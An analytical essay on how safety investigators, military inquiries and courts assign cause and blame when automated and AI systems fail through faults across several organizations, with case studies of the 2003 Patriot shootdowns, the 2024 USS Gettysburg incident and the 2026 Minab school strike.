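# Attributing blame when AI failures arise from interacting faults across organizations

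## What an inquiry into a shared failure has to decide

When an automated system is involved in an accident, several organizations have usually contributed. One company builds the software, another supplies the equipment that feeds it data or displays its output, a third puts the combined system into service, and someone acts on what the screen shows. Official investigators, military commanders and courts all try to work out what went wrong and who is to blame. They ask different questions and can reach different answers about the same event. Most of their methods come from aviation and other transport, and inquiries into AI failures now borrow from these methods.

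In an invented case, a hospital uses one company's image-reading model to flag possible tumours on chest scans. The model misses a small tumour on one patient's scan and reports nothing suspicious, with only 54 per cent confidence. A second company designed the viewing software to show the confidence figure behind a menu, so the doctor sees just "no finding". The doctor, ten hours into a shift with forty scans still waiting, accepts the result. Eight months later, the tumour has spread.

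An inquiry has to decide what happened, what caused it and who should answer for it. It can establish most of what happened from records of the model's output, the screen as the doctor saw it, and the seconds between opening the scan and signing it off. The cause is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the doctor would have looked again if the screen had shown 54 per cent, or whether treatment eight months earlier would have helped. Who should answer for it depends on what each party owed the patient, which cannot be determined from logs. The hospital's roster may well have contributed to the miss, but if there were no more radiologists to hire, its managers may have done nothing wrong. If the viewing company had also skipped a security update that its contract required, that lapse would have broken a duty without causing any of the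 harm.

Courts make a similar division, at least in theory. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed the legal literature in a 2008 report on cause and proof, drawing on the legal scholar Richard Wright. In Wright's account, a court hearing an injury claim asks whether the defendant behaved wrongfully, whether the wrongful part of that behaviour contributed to the injury, and whether some policy or principle still excuses the defendant. Only the second question concerns causation. Wright also found that lawyers and judges often blur the division by using causal language for judgements about responsibility.

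### Causes close to the harm and causes far from it

The immediate cause of a harm is the last event that directly produced it. In the hospital case, that is the doctor's sign-off. A contributing factor is a condition or act whose absence would have made the harm less likely or less severe. The model's miss, the hidden figure and the long shift could all qualify.

That definition follows the one in *Annex 13* (2020), the accident investigation rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. Under the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation report terminology*, a factor contributed only if, without it, the accident, its serious consequences or another contributing factor would *probably* not have occurred. NASA has used "contributing factor" for something that may have contributed but whose removal would not by itself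 have prevented the outcome. So if a rested doctor would probably have accepted the result too, the long shift could count as a contributing factor under the ICAO and NASA definitions but not under the Australian one, even if everyone agreed on the facts. Anyone comparing two reports on the same accident therefore has to check first which definition each report uses.

Some contributing factors exist long before the failure. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) called them latent conditions, or "resident pathogens": weaknesses that designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers leave in a system through their decisions. Reason insisted that these decisions may be mistakes but need not be. One of his examples was the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, where the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. An investigator who looks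 only for the last unsafe act will stop there and miss the earlier events throughout the organization that led to it. The hospital's latent conditions are the menu that hides the confidence figure and the roster that produces ten-hour shifts. Both could have been in place for years, over thousands of scans, without hurting anyone.

Interacting faults are faults in different people, machines or organizations that together produce a harm, which some or all of them would not have produced alone. Reason and two colleagues, in a 2006 paper that the ATSB quotes, wrote that each factor in a complex system's accident may be necessary, but only all of them jointly are sufficient. The fault can lie in how two products work together. The viewing software is a partner system, meaning equipment or a service that the automated system depends on but another organization runs. Each company might have made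 an assumption that seemed reasonable from the inside: the model's makers that doctors would see the confidence figure, and the viewer's designers that any doubtful result would arrive with its own warning.

An inquiry has to decide how far back to trace causes. The roster has a cause too, perhaps a budget, and the budget has its own cause. The ATSB tells its investigators to continue while they are still finding significant problems that some organization could practicably fix, and to stop when they reach factors that no organization could reasonably address. A court would have little reason to adopt this rule, because it is based on usefulness. The stopping point also depends on how the investigator thinks accidents happen. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* contrasts Reason's approach with the domino model of the 1930s, in which four of the five falling dominoes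 concern the person closest to the accident. An investigator who applied the domino model at the hospital would probably stop at the doctor.

### Three kinds of proceeding

Most inquiries into a shared failure take one of three forms. A safety investigation tries to prevent a recurrence and by its own rules does not assign blame or liability. A command investigation is a military inquiry that may recommend discipline as well as corrections. A court case decides legal responsibility.

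| | Safety investigation | Command investigation | Court case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Prevent the next accident | Tell a commander what went wrong, what to correct and whether to discipline anyone | Decide whether a party is legally responsible, and for what |
| **Standard of proof** | Often unstated; about two in three in Australia | In the US services, generally the greater weight of the evidence | More likely than not in civil cases; beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones |
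| **Power to get evidence** | Full access under international rules, with limits on later disclosure | Military records, equipment and personnel; little hold over contractors | Court orders to produce documents and to testify |

In aviation, safety investigations follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Their "sole objective" is prevention, and ICAO even attached a disclaimer to the definition of causes that identifying one does not imply fault or liability. The annex also requires states to keep the investigation separate from any proceeding that apportions blame. In return, investigators must have unrestricted access to all available evidence without delay, and the investigator in charge controls the wreckage and the flight recorders.

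The tradeoff is a limit on how the evidence can be used afterwards. A state may not release witness statements, cockpit voice recordings or the investigators' opinions for purposes other than the investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of release outweighs the harm to future investigations. ICAO reasons that pilots may stop giving candid accounts if those accounts turn up in lawsuits.

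The ATSB reported in 2008 that most safety investigators do not state how sure they must be before they call something a cause. It chose "probable" as its threshold, which it defines as a likelihood of about 66 per cent or more. That falls between the usual civil standard, a little over 50 per cent, and the criminal one, which American survey research put at 90 per cent or higher. The bureau also quotes ICAO guidance that investigators should not withhold a cause merely because readers might infer blame from it, so a no-blame report may still be quite damning.

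An inquiry into a shared failure ends with advice. After a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, sent recommendations to the federal road-safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber (NTSB, 2019). The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days and claimed no money from anyone.

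In a command investigation, a commander appoints an officer to take statements, collect records, and report findings and recommendations up the chain of command. The officer can examine radar recordings and consoles that outsiders cannot, and can order service members to appear, though not to incriminate themselves. But if a contractor built a faulty component, its cooperation depends largely on its contract and its goodwill. The main weakness of a command investigation is its lack of independence. Annex 13 requires an investigating authority that is independent of anyone who could interfere with it, whereas a command investigation reports to the organization it is examining, and sometimes to officers whose own decisions helped create the conditions for the failure. The American services often also run a separate safety investigation and keep its confidential witness statements out of disciplinary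 proceedings.

Courts look for causes in order to assign responsibility. In a 1991 judgment that the ATSB discusses, Australia's High Court said that science uses causation to explain events, whereas in law the question arises when someone has to ascertain or apportion legal responsibility. The court's standard of proof is lower than the ATSB's, at least in civil cases, but more serious accusations require stronger evidence. Australian judges have followed that principle since *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 adultery case. A court can also make one side hand over documents it would rather keep, but only if a party asks. It can also order payment, and in some places the patient in the hospital case could collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, under a rule called joint and several liability.

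### Evidence from the manufacturer

Investigators seldom know a machine as well as the people who built it. Annex 13 partly addresses this by bringing other states into the inquiry. When a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, Indonesia led the inquiry because the accident happened there. Australian specialists helped download and analyse the flight recorders (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, 2019).

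The NTSB goes further and includes the companies in its investigations. It has about 400 employees for some 2,000 aviation cases and 500 rail, road, shipping and pipeline cases a year, according to its page *The Party System*, so it designates outside organizations as parties to an investigation. *Parties to the investigation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits parties to organizations or people whose staff, activities or products were involved in the accident and who can supply qualified technical staff. Where practicable, a party's representative should not have been personally involved in the accident. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, has a right to take part.

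The parties work in groups under an NTSB chairman, who writes a factual report that they check for accuracy. The NTSB then excludes them from the analysis and the drafting, though they may submit proposed findings for the public file. It bars anyone in a legal or litigation role from the entire investigation. The Board's members debate the staff's draft in public and decide by majority vote, with dissents allowed, as NTSB slides explain.

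The aircraft's manufacturer has a conflict of interest because it supplies the technical evidence about the aircraft and may face ruinous claims if the aircraft is at fault. Salon (1999) raised this concern with a former congressman who had chaired a subcommittee overseeing the NTSB. He defended the system and could not recall investigators ever finding that a party had withheld information. In his view, the airline, manufacturer and pilots' union all have this conflict because they all fear liability, and that keeps everyone open and honest.

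This argument has some merit, because an airline has good reason to point out what a manufacturer leaves out. But the absence of detected withholding is weak evidence that none occurred, since successful withholding would go unnoticed. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) raised the concern again, along with reports that companies lobbied officials over the wording of findings. It also noted a proposal to draw more on government laboratories and universities. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a review by the research organization RAND, recommended strengthening the party process rather than abandoning it.

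Mutual checking also requires rivals who can interpret the evidence. Airlines employ engineers who understand aircraft. In the hospital case, the viewing company would want to show that the model was at fault, but it could not inspect the model's internal workings. The patient's family would not qualify as a party because it has no technical staff to offer.

### Why NTSB reports stay out of damages suits

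The U.S. Code bars both sides in a damages suit over an accident from using any part of the National Transportation Safety Board's report, as evidence or in any other way. A bereaved family's lawyer, for example, cannot prove the family's case by giving the jury the report.

The reason is a compromise Congress made in 1934. *Federal Accident Investigations*, by the Justice Department lawyer Jill Dahlmann Rosa (2018), describes how the Commerce Department began investigating air crashes in 1926, published a few full reports, and stopped publishing them when the young industry complained. Officials argued that lawsuits built on the reports might bankrupt airlines, that the department's staff would spend their time testifying, and that pilots, whom the department had no power to compel, would stop talking. Then in 1931 a crash killed Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach. Under public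 pressure, investigators issued one explanation after another, then had to retract them when they found a mechanical defect in every aircraft of that type. Congress responded by requiring a public report on the probable cause of each fatal crash and giving the government subpoena power, but it barred the use of the reports in court.

Courts relaxed the rule for decades but have recently tightened it. In two decisions from the 1960s, appeal courts held that only the Board's opinion on probable cause had to be kept out of evidence, and for decades litigants used the separate factual reports freely. Around 2017 the NTSB began to publish facts and probable cause in a single document. A federal court in Louisiana struck one of these combined reports in 2018, and Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a similar order in Washington State. Courts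 can also strike the opinion of an expert who relied on such a report, as happened to the families' expert in a suit over six fishermen who died when their boat sank off New Jersey. In a Georgia case, the plaintiffs offered to delete the NTSB's name from their complaint and keep the allegations, but the judge did not allow that either.

The subpoena power has weakened the argument about pilots staying silent. A better defence today is probably that jurors might mistake the Board's conclusion for a verdict, even though the Board reaches it by a vote after an inquiry that excludes lawyers and cross-examination. Rosa cites the litigation over the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, in which the judge excluded all the investigation materials and the parties had to assemble their evidence from scratch.

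The bar may not achieve much outside the courtroom. In a passage that the ATSB reproduces, the RAND researchers reported that lawyers on all sides call the Board's findings a "roadmap to liability", and that claimants wait months or years for them before pressing their case. This helps explain a long dispute over the word "cause". ICCAIA, the aerospace manufacturers' council, argued in a 2008 paper for ICAO that the word suggests culprits and invites judges to blame someone, and it accepted "contributing factors" instead. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, asked for the same change in *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports* (2023), arguing that "cause" oversimplifies. Both have a point about accidents with many factors, but they also represent the people whom a finding of cause most often hurts.

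### Rule-based automation and learned systems

Two of the best-documented failures of automation involved rules written by engineers rather than machine learning. The Patriot air-defence system, whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, used such rules to classify targets. MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, used them to push the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. An investigator could read the rules, ask who had approved them, and reproduce each system's response by feeding in the recorded data.

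The hospital's model learned to tell a tumour from a shadow through training, which adjusted a vast number of internal values, or weights, until the model's outputs matched a set of example scans. Nobody wrote the rule it uses. The model works, but people can't read it the way they can read a specification.

Much from the older cases still applies. The hidden confidence figure, the long shift and the untested connection between two companies' products would matter just as much if the software ran on hand-written rules. An inquiry still needs to ask what the operator could see, and what training and time the operator had. Even a learned system has some ordinary rules set by people, such as the cutoff score below which the hospital's model reports "no finding".

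ICAO obliges states to protect any evidence that might be "removed, effaced, lost or destroyed". A model is easier to lose than wreckage in a locked hangar, because a company may replace the model overnight with an update. When the patient's tumour is found eight months later, the hospital may be using a model several versions newer, and investigators cannot examine the old one unless someone saved its weights and settings.

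Reproducing the failure can be difficult even with the right version. A saved imaging model will usually give the same scan the same score, but a chatbot that picks its words partly by chance may not repeat its answer, and a software agent that acted on live websites met conditions that no longer exist. Investigators then have to run the system many times and count how often it fails, but a failure rate alone does not show what caused a particular failure. The ATSB gives the example of an engine type in which 51 per cent of failures come from one manufacturing problem. Investigators would still have to find a link between that problem and the next failure before concluding that it was the cause.

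A learned system also has no explicit rule that investigators can trace to the people who made and reviewed it, as they could with a design choice in MCAS. They have to look instead at decisions around the model, such as which scans went into the training set, what tests the company ran before release, and what it told the hospital about the model's weaknesses. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but so far that is no substitute for a specification.

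Investigators can rerun a learned system after a failure, an advantage they don't have with a wrecked aircraft. They can test a copy of the hospital's model on the same scan a thousand times, with the tumour a little larger or the image a little sharper, at almost no cost. But often only the developer can run such a test, so an inquiry that cannot demand the weights, settings and logs depends on the developer even more heavily than the NTSB depends on manufacturers.

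## Tracing how the faults combined: military shootdowns and a 2026 strike

An inquiry into a shared failure has to establish what each fault was, when it arose and who could have corrected it before anyone can test which faults caused the harm. Shootdowns of friendly aircraft are useful cases because radars and data recorders preserve much of what happened in the final minutes, and because one event often involves several forces with separate chains of command. The loss of a British Tornado in 2003 is unusually well documented. Britain and the United States published their accounts in the same month, and three later reviews examined the same event.

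### The loss of Tornado ZG710

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down ZG710, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by their behaviour and fires interceptor missiles at threats. This battery was there to protect ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles, but its crew could also fire in self-defence.

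The Tornado had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base when the Patriot's computer matched its flight path to that of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly at them. They challenged it with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that prompts aircraft to identify themselves, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

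An RAF board of inquiry worked in parallel with US Army investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the board's findings, gives the immediate cause as a Patriot missile destroying the aircraft. Its list of eight contributory factors is more useful. The board did not rank the factors or assign them to owners, so the owners in the middle column below are inferred from the command arrangements at the time.

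| Contributory factor | Who controlled it | What the board found |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-classification criteria | The US Army and Patriot's software designers | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have fitted the known threat from Iraq |
| Rules of engagement | US commanders | The rules were too weak to stop a crew firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft |
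| Firing doctrine and training | The US Army | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little focus on false alarms |
| Autonomous operation | The battery's US Army superiors | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery and its battalion headquarters | The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded |
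| The Tornado's IFF | The RAF | The IFF had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routing and airspace control | Coalition air planners | The approach procedures took no account of where the Patriots were |
| Orders and instructions | Those who briefed the aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

Coalition aircraft used two IFF codes, an unencrypted one called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery could challenge aircraft in Mode 4 but had no Mode 1 codes, so Mode 4 was its only electronic way to recognize a friendly aircraft. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado, ZG710, responded to any challenge during the mission. It thought a power supply failure was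 the most likely reason, and it learned that some such failures might not show up in the cockpit.

Both crews drew the wrong conclusion from a missing signal. The Patriot crew got no IFF reply and took the track for a missile. The Tornado crew saw no warning light, so they assumed their IFF was working and had no reason to use the procedure for returning home with a failed one.

A list of eight also makes the faults look more separate than they were, since two entries in the table may both result from the late arrival of the battery's communications equipment. Without that equipment, the battery reached battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, so the crew had no wide picture of the airspace. The board thought that such a picture would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado, and it suspected that the same isolation had made the Mode 1 codes hard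 to obtain.

Other faults mattered only in combination. The broad criteria did no harm until the approach procedures allowed a friendly aircraft to fly a matching profile towards a battery. The habit of firing early was dangerous here because the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. The criteria and the training were latent conditions in Reason's sense. They were in place before the war started, whereas the IFF fault may have been only hours old.

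### Two official accounts of the same event

US Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, announced its own conclusions in May 2004. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the Patriot system misidentified the Tornado because the aircraft's IFF transponder had failed. The Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

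None of this contradicts the British facts. The RAF board also accepted that the crew had obeyed their rules, but it investigated the rules themselves, and five of its eight factors concern the Patriot system and the Army's use of it. The only equipment fault in the American announcement is the one in the British aircraft. Someone who read only that announcement would conclude that a British radio had failed and that the American crew had followed instructions.

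A finding of no negligence can produce this effect without anyone being dishonest. Negligence means falling below a required standard, so if the crew met a poor standard, the finding clears them and leaves the standard unexamined.

The US Army's board of inquiry did examine Patriot crew training, in classified reports. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, quotes some unclassified phrases from them. The board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and criticized training built on "rote drills". These criticisms are at least as harsh as anything the RAF wrote about training, and Central Command's announcement included none of them.

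The RAF also had an interest in the outcome, since it was investigating the loss of its own aircraft. Although it could have put all the blame on the Americans, its board found the Tornado's IFF at fault, and the senior RAF commander who reviewed the board's work asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. Findings that go against the investigating organization's own interest deserve extra weight, so the British account is more convincing on this point.

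The remaining factual disagreement is about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, and Hawley says less than 10 seconds. Neither says when that time began, so one may be measuring the whole engagement and the other perhaps only its last stage. The difference matters for judging the crew, because a well-trained crew with a minute might wait to see whether the track changed, while almost anyone with 10 seconds would follow the recommendation on the screen.

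### The second aircraft and the system behind both

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time Patriot's computer had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. A faulty British transponder could not have caused that error, so the second loss suggested weaknesses in Patriot itself or in how American forces were using it.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed both losses and a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that it had taken for an enemy missile site. The task force found that the incidents involved complex chains of events and that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It could still identify weaknesses that the incidents had exposed.

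One was Mode 4, which had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier training exercises. The task force was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. The Tornado's silent transponder therefore looks less like bad luck than it does in Central Command's account. The task force also found that air-defence systems shared and matched their data much less well than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It judged Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to this war.

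Designers had built the automation for heavy missile attacks, in which a slow human would be a liability. But in 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the task force estimated that opportunities for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. Even if units mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat only once in a million observations, two million observations would produce two such errors on average.

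How serious the errors look depends heavily on the denominator. The error rate per observation was tiny, but Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A pilot flying past a battery would reasonably care about both rates. The task force was also right to judge the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine ballistic missiles caused any damage or loss of life.

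Boards of inquiry had already gone through the details of the incidents. Michael Vane, the general commanding the Army's air-defence centre, had instead asked the laboratory how the air-defence branch had got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable. In 2004 Hawley and colleagues read the boards' documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

Their explanation begins with the designers, who automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators. Nobody properly worked out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the information never reached the training courses. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had persuaded its users that the system would not confuse aircraft with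 missiles. Instructors taught routines instead of judgement, and the branch tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. By 2003 the operators were relying on the automation far more than its record justified.

Specialists in human performance could have interrupted this sequence, but Hawley acknowledges that they did not. For 20 years their assessments of Patriot concentrated on features such as controls and displays, while the operator's job changed from working the system by hand to supervising a computer. When tests revealed human errors, officials tended to call them training problems that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed. The Army also assumed that operators would catch the computer's known mistakes, but never tested that assumption.

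"Almost inevitable" is a strong claim to make in hindsight. Crews with the same training also fired correctly at nine real missiles, and a crew taught to doubt its screen might have reacted too slowly to one of them. Better evidence for Hawley's case comes from 2005 and 2006, when the Army prepared and tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq. During the test, crews still fired on friendly aircraft far too often, and the Tornado's transponder played no part in those errors.

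### Following the faults up the chain of command

Hawley explains why Patriot crews trusted their screens but says little about the RAF, the air planners or the commanders above them all. McCarthy's (2013) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, covers all of these. It applies CAST, a method that McCarthy's supervisor, Nancy Leveson, developed. CAST treats safety as a problem of control, in which each level of an organization sets limits on the level below it and depends on information coming back up. The analyst starts with the physical event and works upwards, asking at each level which limit should have prevented the hazard, why it failed, and what the people there believed at the time.

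McCarthy analyzed the Tornado shootdown at each level of command, from the battery and the aircrew, through the battalion headquarters and the RAF air wing, to the land and air commands and finally the combined headquarters in Qatar. This revealed chances to prevent the shootdown that are hard to see in the RAF's list. Battalion headquarters had lost its data link but could still talk to the battery through the relay. It could have told the battery crew to narrow the classification criteria, and the crew could have typed in the new values by hand. Commanders had also chosen to operate the battery in isolation when the communications equipment ran late, because nearby troops needed protection from missiles.

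On the British side, the ground crew checked only Mode 4 before take-off, and apparently no controller noticed during the entire mission that ZG710 was not responding to any IFF interrogations. Liaison officers worked at both the land and air headquarters, but the approach procedures still took aircraft within range of the battery.

The best part of McCarthy's analysis is probably its account of what each group believed. The battery crew believed Mode 4 would be enough to identify friendly aircraft. The RAF air wing believed its ground check had been enough and that the cockpit would warn of any later fault. The battalion may have believed IFF would make up for the missing data link. All three relied on the same safeguard, and none could see that it had stopped working.

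McCarthy based the thesis on the two published summaries, by the Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board, and interviewed nobody. Much of its account of the higher headquarters is therefore conjecture, and McCarthy often concedes that the reasons for a failure there are unclear. An analyst who looks for failures at every level will also tend to find them at every level. The results are better used as a list of people an inquiry should question than as proof that each of them contributed.

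### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Twenty-one years later, an American warship made a similar mistake. Early on 22 December 2024, two Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was responsible for air defence for the carrier's group, mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement and launched an interceptor at each. The first hit its jet after both crew members had ejected, and they survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

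The Navy released its command investigation a year later, on 4 December 2025, with heavy redactions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes it at length. The faults fall into rough chronological order, as they did for the Tornado.

The earliest fault was that the cruiser Gettysburg and the carrier's group had practised too little together. In the 45 days before the shootdown, they had operated together on only seven. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) explains that a joint exercise planned for ten days was cut to two because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast. The Gettysburg also took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, and many of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or return.

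The equipment was also unreliable. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had worked badly for weeks. On the evening of the strikes it was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently and in several ways, sometimes displaying stale data and sometimes failing to match its replies to the tracks on the shared radar picture. The crew did not properly report these failures up the chain of command.

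Smaller problems accumulated in the last hours. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The change surprised the captain of the Gettysburg, who called superiors to voice concern. The crew had to reduce the cruiser's radar coverage for a helicopter landing, while a radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. The watch also changed as the jets were coming back, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Some of the crew believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

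People outside the ship could have intervened. After the launches, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the carrier group's battle watch captain didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators also faulted the admiral commanding the group for not stopping the engagement of the second jet. But the launches came within about a minute of each other, so an order to stop it would have had to be very quick. The five-minute delay is therefore better evidence of poor coordination in the group that night than of a missed chance to save the second crew.

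### The captain's decision and the ship's equipment

Investigators found the captain's decision to shoot wrong given all the information available, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". But they also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained that choice, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. They listed the faulty IFF and Link 16 and the watch team's poor proficiency among the circumstances, but held that the captain had been able to understand and compensate for both.

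The public accounts divide the blame differently. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (sailors speaking up when something looks wrong) and poor cohesion across the group. It mentions neither the captain's decision nor any equipment fault. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators blamed the captain most but found some culpability throughout the chain of command. They also found that the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology, as the Patriot operators had.

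These accounts give equipment the least attention, and one is inconsistent about it. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the event, but soon afterwards lists the malfunctioning IFF and the radar trouble among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. The detailed quotations from the investigation support the list.

Navy officials gave equipment more weight when they briefed reporters. One said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that links a warship's radar, identification and weapons. That money was not for the Gettysburg alone. Another official told TWZ and other outlets that the fault in how Aegis worked with IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. The spending is good evidence that the fault was real and widespread, but it doesn't show how much the fault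 contributed to the shootdown that night.

The officials praised their "industry partners" for correcting the software quickly. Those same companies would need to explain how the faulty code got onto so many ships, and TWZ's account of the briefing does not include an explanation. Command investigators can question a captain far more easily than a contractor, so they will tend to know more about the captain's mistakes than the contractor's.

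The redactions cover names, punishments and many of the conclusions, so it is impossible to judge whether the captain was treated fairly. There are reasonable arguments on both sides. The case against the captain is that the IFF and Link 16 had failed repeatedly for weeks, so anyone in command should have distrusted an "unknown" label, and that several pieces of information pointed to friendly aircraft. In the captain's favour, the operators on watch did not know that the IFF was down, and it is hard to compensate for a failure that nobody has reported.

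It is unclear even whether the captain was dismissed. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, and The Washington Times adds that this came after a standard two-year tour. The Navy uses "relieved" for routine handovers as well as dismissals. A senior official would say only that the Navy had taken "accountability actions". Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, was more open about failures higher in the chain of command. In signing off on the investigation, Wikoff admitted having failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the carrier group, given its equipment and proficiency.

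The headline blame is accurate, but it is narrower than the findings. In both the Gettysburg and Patriot cases, people fired on friendly aircraft that their equipment had failed to identify. The Patriot crew had followed the rules they were given, and Central Command found no negligence. On the Gettysburg, key people had not followed procedures, and investigators judged the captain's decision unreasonable. The difference between the verdicts depended mainly on whether people had followed the rules, which does not measure how much the equipment had contributed.

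### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses AI to combine intelligence and recommend targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help.

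Many people suspected the AI early on. Within a month, a Ukrainian drone developer was calling the strike an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The Pentagon had only just begun its own investigation then.

In September 2026, Bloomberg published the fullest account of the causes so far, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Bloomberg's findings, also lists old data and satellite images, along with Maven. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school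 site as a target.

These faults could easily have combined. If a database still described the site as a military target, software that searched the database for targets could have recommended the school while working as designed. More analysts, or analysts with more time, might have compared the record with a recent image. This sequence is plausible but not established, because the public does not know what the operators saw or how long they looked.

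Some headlines have gone well beyond the evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, mentions only AI as a cause in its title, but its opening paragraph lists the old intelligence and a depleted civilian-protection office. The Pentagon has not officially blamed AI or anything else. The claims come from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to prefer one explanation over another.

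The companies have said little. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to a report that month in The Next Web. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that a human had probably made the final decision.

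Even if all of this is true, the software could still be among the contributing factors. An inquiry that knew which person gave the final approval before the launch would still have to find out whether the recommendation was wrong and whether the screen showed the age of the data. Palantir's statement is also compatible with Bloomberg's account, since over-reliance on a tool is a fault in how an organization uses it. Former officials similarly told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely done what they were programmed to do, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. If so, an inquiry would have to ask who set the pace and whether anyone had checked how many targets a reviewer could properly examine in a day.

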